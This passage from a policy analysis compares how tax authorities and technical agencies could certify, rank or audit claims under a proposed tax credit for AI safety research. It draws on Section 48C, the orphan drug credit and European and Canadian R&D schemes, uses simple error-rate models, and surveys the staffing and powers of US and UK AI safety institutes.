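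The critic project could not apply for the Section 48C credit because research facilities are not eligible. A factory that is also used for research may be eligible, according to the IRS's *Common Themes and Issues Seen in Concept Papers Submitted in § 48C(e)*. But Section 48C is a working example of a tax authority and a technical agency sharing one decision, and a safety credit could use the same procedure.

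### From concept paper to working factory

The IRS's *Additional Guidance Issued on Energy Credit Allocations* (2024) divides the second round of the $10 billion programme into 16 steps. Companies first submitted a concept paper of up to five pages and a spreadsheet of project data between 22 May and 21 June 2024. The Department of Energy checked whether each project seemed eligible, scored it and sent a letter encouraging or discouraging a full application. Only companies that had submitted a concept paper could apply, but they could do so even if the letter discouraged them.

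The department discouraged some companies for fairly basic reasons. Some had not chosen a site. Others promised to make "electric grid components" without specifying which ones. Still others proposed a power plant, when the credit covers factories that make power plant equipment. The IRS published a summary of these problems before full applications were due. The same early warning would help, for example, an AI developer that had described its whole project as "alignment research".

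The full application had a 30-page narrative, a five-page plan for workers and the local community, a cash flow model and supporting documents. Companies had 50 days to prepare it, until 18 October 2024. The department first set aside applications that were ineligible or too incomplete to evaluate. Reviewers then scored the rest on commercial viability, effect on greenhouse gas emissions, contribution to US supply chains, and engagement with workers and the community. The department could not recommend a project that had no reasonable expectation of commercial viability.

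According to the IRS's detailed guidance, the department could consider 14 policy factors as well as the scores when ranking projects. These factors included the mix of technologies, regions and company sizes among the winners. The guidance gives them no weights, so a high-scoring project could lose its place to a lower-scoring one in a neglected region. The department could also investigate whether an applicant had connections that might put US supply chains at risk.

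The department then sent its recommendations and ranking to the IRS, which announced the awards on 10 January 2025, 12 weeks after the application deadline. Each successful company received a letter stating its share of the credit.

A winner has two years to show that it has the permits to start construction and has kept the promises in its application, such as sales contracts or agreements with unions. If the evidence is sufficient, the IRS sends a certification letter. Unlike the scientific certificate that German companies need, this letter mainly confirms that the company is ready to build. The company then has two more years to put the factory into service, which means having it ready for its intended use. The 2009 programme allowed one year for the first stage and three for the second. A company that misses either deadline loses its credit. Otherwise, it claims the credit on its tax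 return for the year the factory enters service.

A company also loses its allocation if it significantly changes its plans after receiving its allocation letter. The IRS (2023) treats a change as significant if a reasonable person would conclude that it might have influenced the ranking or the award. Moving the factory to a different census tract, a small area used for population statistics, counts as a significant change.

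This rule makes sense for a factory, whose site and product a company can fix in advance, but it would be a poor rule for research. If the critic's team found after six months that its training method did not work and tried a different one, reviewers might well have ranked the new plan differently. The developer could then lose its credit because it responded sensibly to its own results. An allocated safety credit would need something closer to the French revisable ruling.

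### What each agency decides

The IRS signs the letters, but it can give a credit only to projects that the Department of Energy recommends.

| Question | Department of Energy | IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company prepare a full application? | Sends a letter of encouragement or discouragement | Leaves this to the department |
| Does the project deserve a credit? | Reviews, scores and ranks it | Accepts or rejects it on the basis of the ranking |
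| How much credit does it receive? | Reviews the investment plans | Sets the amount from the planned investment |
| Is the company ready to build? | Checks the evidence | Sends the certification letter |
| Is the factory in service? | Receives and acknowledges the company's notice | Receives the tax return with the claim |
| Did the project and its equipment really qualify? | Gives advice if the IRS asks | Decides in an audit |

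The last row means that an award does not guarantee the credit. The IRS warns that neither an allocation nor a certification establishes that the project is eligible. It can examine the claim later, consult the department where appropriate and decide that the project or some of its equipment never qualified. A company could therefore win the competition, spend four years building the factory and then lose the credit in an audit.

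The IRS would probably hesitate to overrule the department's engineers on a technical question, since it would be asking the same department for advice. Disputes over costs or wages seem more likely. A safety credit could make the scientific finding binding, as a favourable ruling is in France.

Section 48C also has rules for investments with more than one purpose, which the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation lacks. If only part of a factory will make eligible equipment, the company may include only the costs of that part. Some eligible equipment reduces emissions only indirectly. The IRS gives the example of diamond wire saws, which solar cell makers use to slice silicon but which can also cut silicon for computer chips. The applicant must show, with evidence such as sales agreements or a market analysis, that customers will mainly use the saws to make solar equipment.

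The critic's developer could be asked for similar evidence. It would have no sales agreements for a tool it uses itself, but it could show whether its engineers used the critic to block deceptive answers or mostly to improve a product's accuracy. Dividing the costs would be harder than it is for a factory, where a company can measure how much floor space it uses to make solar parts. A single training run may make a model both more honest and more useful.

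### Who reviews the applications

The Department of Energy's *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit (48C)*, its main web page on the programme, includes an open call for reviewers. People with relevant experience could volunteer by email, and the department contacted those it needed. It planned to use three groups:

| Reviewer | Task | Hours per application | Usual pay per application |
|---|---|---|---|
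| Special purpose reviewer | Early-career specialist who analyses particular parts | 3–5 | $300–500 |
| Super reviewer | Senior expert who scores one of the four criteria | 6–8 | $800–1,000 |
| General reviewer | Senior expert in the technology who scores all four | 8–12 | $800–1,200 |

Reviewers from outside the federal government also received about $500 for training and paperwork. Federal employees received no stipend. Each application was to have four super reviewers, one for each criterion. Towards the end of the review, the super reviewers and general reviewers were to meet for up to two days to discuss and combine their scores.

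The review is inexpensive compared with the $6 billion awarded in the second round. If each application also had one general and one special purpose reviewer, it would take 35 to 49 hours to review and cost $4,300 to $5,700 in fees. Fees for 350 applications would total roughly $2 million at most, excluding the $500 payments, meetings and the department's own staff.

The government would have trouble hiring reviewers for a safety credit at the same rate, about $100 an hour, because AI developers pay senior researchers much more. But it could afford to raise the rate. Ten times the upper figure would be $57,000 per application, or 0.6 percent of the critic's $10 million credit. The shortage of independent people who understand scalable oversight would be harder to fix with money.

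The Department of Energy screened its reviewers before they saw any applications. According to its brochure for volunteers, *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Tax Credit*, reviewers had to sign forms on confidentiality, conflicts of interest, taxpayers' data and participation in foreign governments' talent recruitment programmes. They also gave fingerprints, went through a background investigation and attended training on the rules and scoring. A contractor, KBC Energy Solutions, helped with this process. The IRS required reviewers to report their own conflicts of interest and those of their organisations.

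Conflicts of interest are harder to detect in ranking than in certification. A certifier with no ties to the critic's developer has little reason to treat the critic unfairly. In a ranking, a reviewer with no ties to that developer might still have a friend at a rival, and could help the rival by giving the critic a low score. Reviewers would therefore need to disclose their ties to every serious competitor in the round. In AI safety, a few developers employ or fund much of the field, so this requirement could exclude many of the best-qualified people.

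### What a refused company can do

A company that is refused the credit has little recourse. *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit* (2009), the IRS notice that opened the first competition, gave companies no right to a conference or an appeal within either agency over the department's recommendation, the size of the award or the decision on certification.

In the 2024 round, a refused applicant could ask the department for a debriefing within 30 business days. The department would explain the application's strengths and weaknesses so that the company could write a better one for a future round. Companies that applied despite receiving a letter of discouragement could not get a debriefing, so the applicants who most clearly disagreed with the department's first assessment received the least explanation. First-round applicants with a written debrief letter could also request a 15-minute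 virtual session.

Applicants cannot appeal, partly because the department ranks them. When a Canadian company objects to a refusal, nobody else's credit depends on the outcome. If a Section 48C applicant won an appeal after the IRS had awarded all the available credits, the IRS would have to take credits back from a winner or exceed the legal limit. A government could set aside some credits for successful appeals, but this would leave less for the first decisions. A rejected company could also reapply in a second round, as the department allowed in 2024. This would not help if there were no second round, or if a competitor had solved the problem in the meantime.

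### The winners and the unused money

The IRS awarded about $4 billion to over 100 projects in March 2024 and about $6 billion to over 140 in January 2025. In the second round, companies submitted more than 800 concept papers seeking about $40 billion. They then submitted full applications for about 350 projects, seeking over $16 billion in total.

Fewer than half of the concept papers led to an application. This probably saved the reviewers thousands of hours, though some companies will have dropped out for their own reasons. About 40 percent of the applicants won, with an average award of roughly $43 million. Requests exceeded the available credit by at least $10 billion, so the IRS would have had to refuse many companies even if every application had met the conditions. The number of refusals therefore can't be used to estimate how many applicants failed to meet them.

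Companies that win a credit do not always build their projects. The 2009 competition awarded $2.3 billion to 183 projects, but some companies never used all of their credit, and in 2013 the government held another competition for the $150 million that was left. Winners can drop out when financing fails or demand changes. In the current programme, a company may also prefer the separate credit for producing energy components, since it cannot claim both that credit and Section 48C for the same facility.

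Under the 2022 law, when a winner's certification was revoked, its credits became available to another company. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ended this for the $10 billion programme, so the government now keeps the money. A company just below the cut-off in January 2025 can no longer receive credits from a certified project above it that fails.

The final number of completed projects will not be known for years. First-round winners had until about the end of March 2026 to submit evidence for certification, and second-round winners have until January 2027. With two more years for construction, the last factories could enter service in early 2029 or slightly later. The law requires the programme to publish the names of companies with certified projects and the size of their awards. If a safety credit followed the same timetable, officials might need five years to learn whether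 they had chosen the right projects, and by then the models those projects studied would be long out of date.

### Why rank projects at all?

If a tax credit has no cap, a certifier can approve every project that passes its test, and the government pays whatever that costs. With a capped credit, officials also need a rule for dividing the money when qualifying projects ask for more than the cap. They could take applications in the order they arrive, draw lots or give everyone a smaller share. Congress and the energy department chose to look for the best projects, so reviewers had to judge the quality of each one.

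The government can keep these two decisions separate. In a 2007 notice about an older credit for advanced coal plants, the IRS said the department would rank projects that already had certification against one another, with a strong preference for those that captured carbon dioxide. An applicant that lost at the second stage still knew that it had passed the first. If a safety credit worked the same way, the critic's developer would learn whether reviewers thought its work was not safety research or preferred other projects, and later applicants could use the record to see what counted as safety research.

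Energy factories are easier to rank than safety research because reviewers can compare the tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, or the cost per tonne, even if the forecasts are rough. There is no equivalent unit for comparing a critic that catches deceptive answers, a method for reading a model's internal activity and a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Benchmark scores will not provide one, since Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores mainly tracked general capability. Reviewers would have to rely on their own views about which dangers are most serious and which methods are most promising.

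Those views differ widely, and ranking would tend to put projects that divide the experts at a disadvantage. Suppose one reviewer thinks scalable oversight is urgent and gives the critic 9 out of 10, while another considers it capability research and gives it 3. A modest project that both reviewers rate at 7 would rank above the critic, which averages 6, even if the critic had a better chance of producing something important. Many borderline claims would therefore lose in a competitive round without anyone deciding that they failed the test.

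This may be acceptable if the pot is small and clearly valuable projects would use it up. The critic would then lose to work whose safety purpose nobody doubts. But it would be a serious weakness if the most useful research in a young field is often controversial, which seems likely. Officials could reduce the problem by reserving part of the pot for projects that at least one reviewer strongly supports.

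Allocation has one advantage for dual-purpose work. Section 48C reviewers consider whether a project needs the credit, and the department can favour projects that would fall just short of being worthwhile without it. The research credits in Britain, France, Germany and Canada don't depend on whether a project needs them. The critic's developer may have planned its project anyway to improve a commercial product, in which case a $10 million credit would buy no extra safety research. A reviewer in an allocation round could rank the project low for this reason without ruling it ineligible.

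Companies will say they need the money, but reviewers can ask for evidence, such as the project's budget with and without the credit or a record of similar plans that management rejected. Reviewers would also have to drop some of the Section 48C criteria, because the energy programme favours projects that are likely to make money. A safety credit would often do more good by funding research that customers won't pay for.

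Competition also weakens the incentive. If the critic's developer is certain to receive $10 million when its work qualifies, it can plan on the full amount. If it expects the 40 percent success rate of the second Section 48C round, the credit is worth $4 million on average, and a cautious manager may ignore it. In that round, more than eight months passed between the published guidance and the awards. An AI team would probably start its experiments before it had an answer, which makes it harder to argue that the credit caused the research.

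At that point a government should consider paying a grant instead. Tax credits are usually attractive because any qualifying company can claim them without officials having to choose between projects. Allocating the credit removes this advantage, and companies still get the money only after finishing the work. A grant agency with the same reviewers could pay in advance, which would help small safety companies most, and could stop paying if a project went badly. The strongest argument for keeping the tax credit may be that Congress sometimes finds it easier to pass a tax break than to approve new spending.

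### Two credits for medical research

The orphan drug credit shows how a technical agency can help decide who qualifies for a tax credit without rationing it. A drug company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to designate a drug as a treatment for a rare disease. The disease must generally affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must show that it can't expect to recover its costs from US sales. The company also has to give a scientific reason to think the drug might work. Once the drug is designated, the company can claim a credit for 25 percent of its qualifying spending on clinical trials for that disease.

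There is no cap, so one company's designation does not reduce what others can receive, and FDA scientists do not compare one rare disease with another. The IRS can still check the costs. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modelled their proposed safety credit partly on this credit. It is hard to copy for AI safety because the FDA can use a patient count. Experts may argue about how many patients a disease has, but they agree on what they are counting.

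Even with a numerical limit, companies have a reason to define a disease narrowly enough to fall below it. The FDA therefore asks a company that wants a designation for only some patients with a common disease to explain why the drug would be unsuitable for the rest. A safety certifier could similarly ask the critic's developer why the part that catches deception should count as a separate project if the method makes answers more accurate in general.

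In 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act, Congress created a therapeutic discovery credit for companies with no more than 250 employees, capped at $1 billion in total. The credit was meant to cover half of a company's qualifying costs in 2009 and 2010, and a company could take a cash grant instead. The Department of Health and Human Services reviewed whether each project had a reasonable potential to produce new treatments, reduce long-term healthcare costs or significantly advance the search for a cure for cancer. The IRS then made the awards.

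Officials approved 4,606 projects from 2,923 companies, far more than the available money could fund in full. The IRS spread the money evenly instead of paying the best projects in full, with a maximum of about $244,479 per project. Smaller projects received less, so the average was about $217,000. For a company that had spent $10 million and hoped to recover half, the award covered less than 3 percent of its costs.

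Because the shares were equal, reviewers did not have to decide whether a cancer drug deserved more than a diabetes test. Like a certifier, they only had to decide whether each project passed, and the number of approvals determined the payment. But when every project receives the same maximum, a company can gain by presenting one large project as several smaller ones. The critic's developer could describe its work on planted lies, unfamiliar lies and long computer programs as three projects and ask for three shares. Reviewers would then have to decide where one project ended and the next began. A payment of a few hundred thousand dollars would also be too small to affect whether anyone did a $40 million project.

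## Which arrangement makes the fewest costly mistakes on borderline claims?

The schemes differ in who judges the science, when that person sees the project, and what a company can do about a wrong answer. The last column of the table shows whether the government caps the total credit it will grant.

| Scheme | Who judges the science | When | Does the answer bind? | Time limit | Who may apply | After a refusal | Total cap |
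|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK enquiry, US examination | Tax officer, sometimes with a specialist | After filing | Yes, subject to appeal | UK: about a year to open; US: three years to demand tax | Nobody applies; the authority chooses | Internal review, then tribunal or court | None |
| UK pilot | HMRC officer | Before filing | Assurance with no basis in statute | 40 days (target) | Small and medium-sized companies | No appeal; may still claim | None |
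| French rescrit | Ministry experts, or a tax official who may consult them | At least six months before the return is due | Yes, on the science | Three months, then tacit approval | Any company | Second examination; may still claim | None |
| German certificate | BSFZ | Before, during or after the work | Yes; no allowance without it | About three months (target) | Every claimant must | Formal objection | None, but a limit per company |
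| Canadian pre-claim approval | CRA technical advisor | Before the work | Approves the science for up to three years | Eight weeks | Gross income below C$25 million | No objection; may still claim | None |
| Canadian review | CRA technical advisor | After filing | Yes, subject to appeal | 180 days (target, refundable claims) | Nobody applies; the CRA chooses | Objection, then Tax Court | None |
| US Section 48C | Department of Energy reviewers | Before the factory opens | Needed for an award, but the IRS can still audit | 12 weeks in the 2024 round | Companies with eligible factories | Debriefing only | $10 billion |

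The critic's developer would probably be paid without a technical review in Britain or the United States, and in Canada too unless the CRA selected its claim for review. France or Germany could give the developer a binding answer on the science before the first training run, though the German allowance would be far smaller. In a competition like Section 48C, the developer could qualify and still not receive a credit.

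HMRC and the Canada Revenue Agency's *How to apply for pre-claim approval* (2026) set size limits that would exclude a large developer from both advance services. These limits are sensible for ordinary research relief, since neither authority could answer everyone. Under a safety credit, though, a handful of developers would probably make most of the large claims. Wrongly approving the critic would cost as much as wrongly approving 100 credits of $100,000 each.

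### A model of 100 claims

No country has published error rates for both false approvals and false refusals, so any comparison has to start from assumptions. Suppose 100 companies each make a borderline claim, and a perfect judge would accept exactly 50 of them. Under audit, the tax authority examines a share $s$ of the claims, chosen at random, and judges a share $a$ of those correctly. It pays all the others. On average the mistakes are:

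$$\text{false approvals} = 50(1 - sa) \qquad \text{false refusals} = 50s(1 - a)$$

If the authority examines 20 percent of claims and judges 70 percent of those correctly, it examines 10 of the 50 undeserving claims and catches seven, so the government pays the other 43. It also examines 10 deserving claims and wrongly refuses three. If a technical reviewer must instead certify every claim and is right 85 percent of the time, the government pays 7.5 undeserving claims and refuses 7.5 deserving ones.

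Compared with audit, certification therefore produces 35.5 fewer false approvals and 4.5 more false refusals, and it takes 100 reviews instead of 20. If each claim is worth $10 million, undeserving companies receive $75 million under certification and $430 million under audit. Fees in the energy programme are at most $5,700 a file. Even at ten times that, the 80 extra reviews would cost only about $4.6 million. At $5,700 a file, they would cost more than they saved if the average credit were below about $13,000.

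The extra false refusals matter more than the reviewers' fees. With these numbers, audit is better only if refusing a deserving company does about eight times as much harm as paying an undeserving one. That ratio is more plausible than it may seem, because a wrong payment moves money from taxpayers to a company without destroying it. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) cites an estimate that raising one dollar of tax costs the economy about 25 cents. On that basis, a wrongly paid $10 million credit costs society around $2.5 million, so a false refusal would have to cost about $20 million to justify light auditing.

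A refusal could do that much damage if it led a small company to drop a method that every developer would otherwise have used. It would do much less if the critic's developer carried on, as it probably would, because the critic also improves a product. So false refusals are likely to do the most harm when they affect small companies that do little except safety research, and the least when they affect large projects with a commercial use.

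### When the ranking changes

The next table varies the assumptions. Its last column shows how many times worse a false refusal must be than a false approval before the original light audit, which examines 20 percent of claims, becomes the better arrangement.

| Arrangement | False approvals | False refusals | Reviews | Light audit is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% examined, 70% accuracy | 43 | 3 | 20 | (baseline) |
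| 20% examined, 100% accuracy | 40 | 0 | 20 | Never |
| 50% examined, 70% accuracy | 32.5 | 7.5 | 50 | 2.3 times |
| All examined, 70% accuracy | 15 | 15 | 100 | 2.3 times |
| All examined, 85% accuracy | 7.5 | 7.5 | 100 | 7.9 times |
| All examined, 95% accuracy | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | Never |

Even examiners who never made a mistake would let 40 undeserving claims through if they saw only one claim in five. Hiring scientists for HMRC or the IRS would therefore do little to reduce false approvals unless the agencies also examined more claims. Choosing claims by risk helps somewhat. If 15 of the 20 examined claims were undeserving, officers with 70 percent accuracy would reduce false approvals to 39.5 and false refusals to 1.5.

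If wrongly approving a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, certification beats the light audit as long as its reviewers are right more than 54 percent of the time. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, they need to be right about 74 percent of the time. A government that mainly worries about losing good research should therefore choose its certifiers much more carefully than one that mainly worries about waste.

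Uncertainty can also cause losses that never appear in an authority's records, because some deserving companies are too worried about repayment to claim. If five of the 50 deserving companies stay away under audit, the number that go without the credit, including those wrongly refused, rises from 3 to 7.7. Certification then does better on both kinds of mistake. But certification can deter companies too. If its paperwork drove away ten deserving companies while audit deterred none, 16 would go without the credit. Light audit would then be better if denying the credit to a deserving company mattered more than 2.7 times as much as a false approval.

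The rows for full examination apply equally to certification before filing and to an audit of every claim afterwards, so the arithmetic is no basis for preferring either. To choose, a government has to know how companies respond to each and what a reviewer can see at each stage.

### Why companies avoid asking

The model also assumes that certification is compulsory. Where it is optional, as in France, most companies don't apply for it. American taxpayers also rarely ask for advance rulings on their taxes. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that in 2007 the IRS issued only 1,436 private letter rulings, its main form of advance ruling, while taxpayers filed 79,479 appeals within the IRS and 30,869 court cases. The fee does not seem to explain why rulings are so rare. It had reached $10,000 by 2007, but rulings were already rare before 1987, when the IRS charged nothing.

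Givati argues that a taxpayer with an ambiguous case usually does better by not requesting a ruling. Audit rates for most American returns were around 1 percent, while a request guarantees scrutiny. Some large companies were audited nearly every year, but a request could still hurt them, because it draws attention to a doubtful item that an auditor may overlook in a long return. Similarly, the critic might be one line among 50 on the developer's research form, and requesting a ruling would bring it to a specialist's attention.

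Givati also argues that companies have a reason to avoid asking for rulings because the officials who write them at IRS headquarters usually know more than the auditors in local offices. A company can keep any mistake in its favour and appeal the rest, so it gains from an examiner who makes more mistakes in both directions. If he is right, giving a voluntary service more expert scientists would make it less attractive to companies with weak claims.

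Officials are also more careful with rulings than with audits. The IRS has published its rulings since 1977, without the taxpayers' names, and lawyers and courts often cite them as precedent although the law forbids it. If an auditor accepts the critic, only one company's tax bill is affected, but a published ruling that accepts it would invite every developer with a similar tool to claim, so the IRS would have more reason to refuse.

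Givati finds two advantages in asking for a ruling, and neither helps much here. A ruling protects the company from penalties, but companies with a defensible reading of the law rarely face them. A taxpayer can also hint that it will abandon its plan if the answer is no, which may worry officials because they would then collect less tax. With a research credit, the treasury saves the credit when a company abandons its project, so this threat would work only on an agency that wanted the research done.

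His explanation fits the figures, but he does not test it directly, and some of those appeals may have concerned disputes that no ruling could have prevented. Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2016), in *Boon or Bane?*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model, in which taxpayers who face a lot of uncertainty often don't request rulings even when the fee is low. In their model, an authority that wants to maximise revenue offers rulings if they substantially cut its audit costs or help it detect ambiguous issues, but taxpayers are trying to avoid that detection.

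Suppose certification is optional in the 100-claim model, and ten deserving companies ask for it but no undeserving ones do. Everyone else gets a light audit. The government still pays all 43 undeserving claims, because no scientist reviews them. Voluntary certification can reassure honest companies, but preventing many false approvals requires a compulsory check.

### Judging before or after the act

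Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company can face liability, which makes it pay for harm after an accident, or regulation, which makes it meet a safety standard before it may operate. The company spends $x$ on care, and an accident then happens with probability $p(x)$ and does harm $h$. Victims sue with probability $q$, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, $y$. Under liability, it therefore chooses the level of care that minimises:

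$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

If victims sue only one time in five, a company that could do $10 million of harm takes only as much care as $2 million of harm would justify. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell concludes that regulation is better when lawsuits are unlikely or when companies are poor or much alike.

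An audit rate of 20 percent corresponds to a low $q$, and a start-up that has already spent its credit has a low $y$. Both favour deciding claims in advance. For a large developer, checking claims afterwards can be better. In Shavell's model, liability alone gives the best possible result if victims always sue and the company can always pay. The equivalent for a tax credit would be a company that can afford to repay the credit and whose claims all receive a technical audit.

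*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists administrative cost and differences in knowledge as further factors. The company nearly always knows more about its project than an official does, particularly before the work begins, which is a reason to delay part of the decision until records exist.

A government might try to make up for a low audit rate with heavier penalties. In the 100-claim model, an undeserving claim has a 14 percent chance of rejection, so the penalty on a $10 million credit would have to be about $61 million to make the claim worth nothing on average. But deserving companies would face a 6 percent risk of the same penalty, so a cautious finance director would probably advise against claiming.

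Schwartzstein and Shleifer built their theory around this kind of fear. In their model, courts sometimes hold safe companies liable by mistake, and the risk deters some from operating. If society gains more from the activity than the company does, it can be worth screening companies in advance and protecting those that pass. Research credits exist because of the same gap between public and private benefit, so the argument applies quite well to them. However, a tax credit is a subsidy, and the basic model rules out subsidies, although Schwartzstein and Shleifer do not think that allowing costly subsidies would change the main results.

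They also ask how much protection approval should give. If an activity is worth having even when the regulator approved it by mistake, they would fully protect the company from later liability. Otherwise, they would have it face a reduced penalty. Wrongly approving a critic would mostly subsidise product development that was going to happen anyway, which is a reason to let the tax authority recover at least some of the money.

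When to review a claim is a separate question from how detailed the law should be. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content officials settle before people act, from standards, whose content they settle afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for officials to apply. For example, a rule might accept any project that lowers a named deception score by 10 percent without raising accuracy. Writing good rules like this for a handful of claims a year would be expensive, and new models could make them obsolete. "Research that serves safety" is a standard, and an agency can use an advance certificate to settle what that standard means for one company's project without writing a rule for every project.

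Standards carry the risk that large claimants will influence what is required of them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that watches how companies behave before it decides what to require. In the model, companies that are large relative to their market choose their behaviour partly to influence the requirement. If three developers did most of the work on scalable oversight and all of them booked product tuning as safety research, an examiner might later take this for normal practice.

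### A plan and a finished project

Taxpayers usually ask for advance rulings about transactions they are contemplating, according to the IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004). A research team cannot describe its project as exactly as a company can describe a sale contract it is going to sign, because the team does not yet know how its experiments will turn out.

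But a plan is better evidence of whether engineers already knew how to build a reliable critic, because that is easiest to judge before anyone has built one. The Canada Revenue Agency's instructions for pre-claim approval, *Complete your application*, require companies to explain what they did to establish that existing knowledge could not solve the problem, such as reading papers and patents or consulting experts, and to describe any trials with existing methods. A reviewer who reads this at the time does not have to reconstruct what the field knew three years earlier.

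Finished work is better evidence than a plan on almost everything else, because the logs record what the team did. A developer can sincerely plan a safety project and then, under pressure to ship a product, spend most of the money on other work.

Suppose certification approves 42.5 deserving plans and a fifth of those companies then do work that doesn't qualify. If nobody checks the work, the government pays another 8.5 undeserving claims, and false approvals more than double, from 7.5 to 16. Even an accurate certifier cannot prevent this, because the plans qualified when the certifier read them.

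### How far expert reviewers agree

The 85 percent figure for a technical reviewer needs some support. Nobody seems to have had two sets of reviewers judge the same research tax claims, but machine-learning researchers have run this test on their own papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26 percent). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed on about 38 percent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

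If two reviewers make independent mistakes and each is right with probability $c$, they disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$. At 85 percent accuracy, they would disagree 25.5 percent of the time, very close to the 2014 result. But both committees rejected most of the papers, and many of those were presumably easy decisions. Borderline claims are by definition hard, so 75 percent accuracy may be a safer guess. Certification would then make 12.5 mistakes of each kind, and light audit would be better if a false refusal were more than 3.2 times as bad as a false approval.

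Using more reviewers can raise accuracy further. If three reviewers are each right 75 percent of the time and the majority decides, the panel is right about 84 percent of the time. That calculation assumes their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful in a small field. Three researchers who all regard scalable oversight as capability research would reject the critic unanimously, and the tax authority would learn nothing from their agreement about whether they were right.

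The effect of a second opinion depends on how a government uses it. Suppose refused companies can ask for a new reviewer whose decision is final, as in the French second examination, and all of them do. If each reviewer is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, false refusals fall from 7.5 to 1.1, but false approvals rise from 7.5 to 13.9, so the total stays at 15. An appeal open only to refused companies therefore replaces false refusals with as many false approvals, unless companies with weak claims are less likely to appeal. A government that considers false refusals much worse should accept this trade.

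### What a backlog does under tacit approval

In the model so far, the certifier has decided every claim on time. Under France's tacit approval rule, a claim is approved automatically if the certifier misses the deadline. If a certifier that is 85 percent accurate misses the deadline on 20 of the 100 claims, false approvals rise from 7.5 to 16, while false refusals fall to 6. If it misses the deadline on half the claims, false approvals reach almost 29.

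If the certifier reviews only one file in five, the government pays 41.5 undeserving claims, the same number as with equally accurate auditors who examine 20 percent of claims. Tacit approval is worse than a light audit in one respect, because it binds the tax authority from the day the deadline passes, while an unexamined claim under audit stays open to challenge for a year or more. Companies with weak projects would also have good reason to apply when they knew the office was busiest.

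Treating silence as refusal reverses the numbers, with 16 false refusals and 6 false approvals when 20 files are late. For a large claim, a government could avoid both defaults by giving the company a provisional credit when the deadline passes, to be repaid if the reviewer later refuses the claim, or by automatically sending the file to an outside panel.

### Certifying the science first and auditing the work later

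Plans and finished projects are good evidence for different questions, so a government can ask each question when the better evidence is available. Before the work starts, a technical reviewer decides whether the problem is unsolved, whether the planned experiments could solve it and whether a solution would serve safety. After the company files its claim, an auditor checks whether it did the work and what the work cost. Canada's pre-claim approval and the French rescrit already divide the review of research claims roughly this way, though neither covers safety.

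Shavell's results support the combination. In his model, it is best to use a standard and liability together when lawsuits are neither certain nor very rare, and the standard should usually be lower than it would be without liability. A certifier backed by reliable audits could similarly approve a doubtful plan and resolve the doubt later by checking the logs. If audits are very rare, the later check adds nothing in his model, and the outcome depends entirely on the standard set in advance.

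This works only if the certificate is specific. The critic's certificate might record that no published method reliably caught deceptive answers in long programs, that the team would test the critic on kinds of lie it had not seen in training, and that the team would report deception and accuracy separately. The auditor could compare the logs with these statements without reassessing whether the problem had been hard. The original reviewer could amend the certificate if the team changed its method for scientific reasons, but if the team stopped measuring deception, the company would lose the credit for the later runs.

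In the 100-claim model, the certifier approves 50 projects, so auditing all of them brings the total to 150 checks. The audits are narrower than a full scientific review, but someone with technical expertise would still have to read the logs. That work is much easier to justify for a $10 million credit than for a $20,000 one.

One technical audit of each finished project would take only 100 reviews and would catch changes of plan. Its main drawback is that companies must start work without knowing whether they will get the credit. A large developer can bear that risk, but an answer a year after the experiments may be useless to the safety company with 15 employees, which could not have paid for them without the credit. Britain and Canada are therefore right to offer early answers to small companies, but a safety credit that copied their size limits would also need to examine every large claim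 after filing.

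## Do AI safety institutes have the expertise, staff and legal powers to certify research?

A government that examined every large safety claim would need reviewers who know how advanced AI models fail. AI safety institutes employ such people, while tax authorities have had little reason to hire them. But the institutes have mostly tested models, and no government is known to have given one the power to certify research for tax purposes.

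### What the institutes do now

The US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It is still part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it writes guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates American and foreign AI systems. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its listed tasks do not include certifying or licensing anyone.

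In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff test models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often on versions whose safeguards the developer had weakened or removed. Neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on what it finds. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

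The centre also has little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November, gives a figure of $10 million a year, apparently leaving out the loan. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the centre's funding, and Associated Press reports about eight times. Because they start from different American figures, both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

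The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no direct regulatory powers, but developers use its findings. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart.

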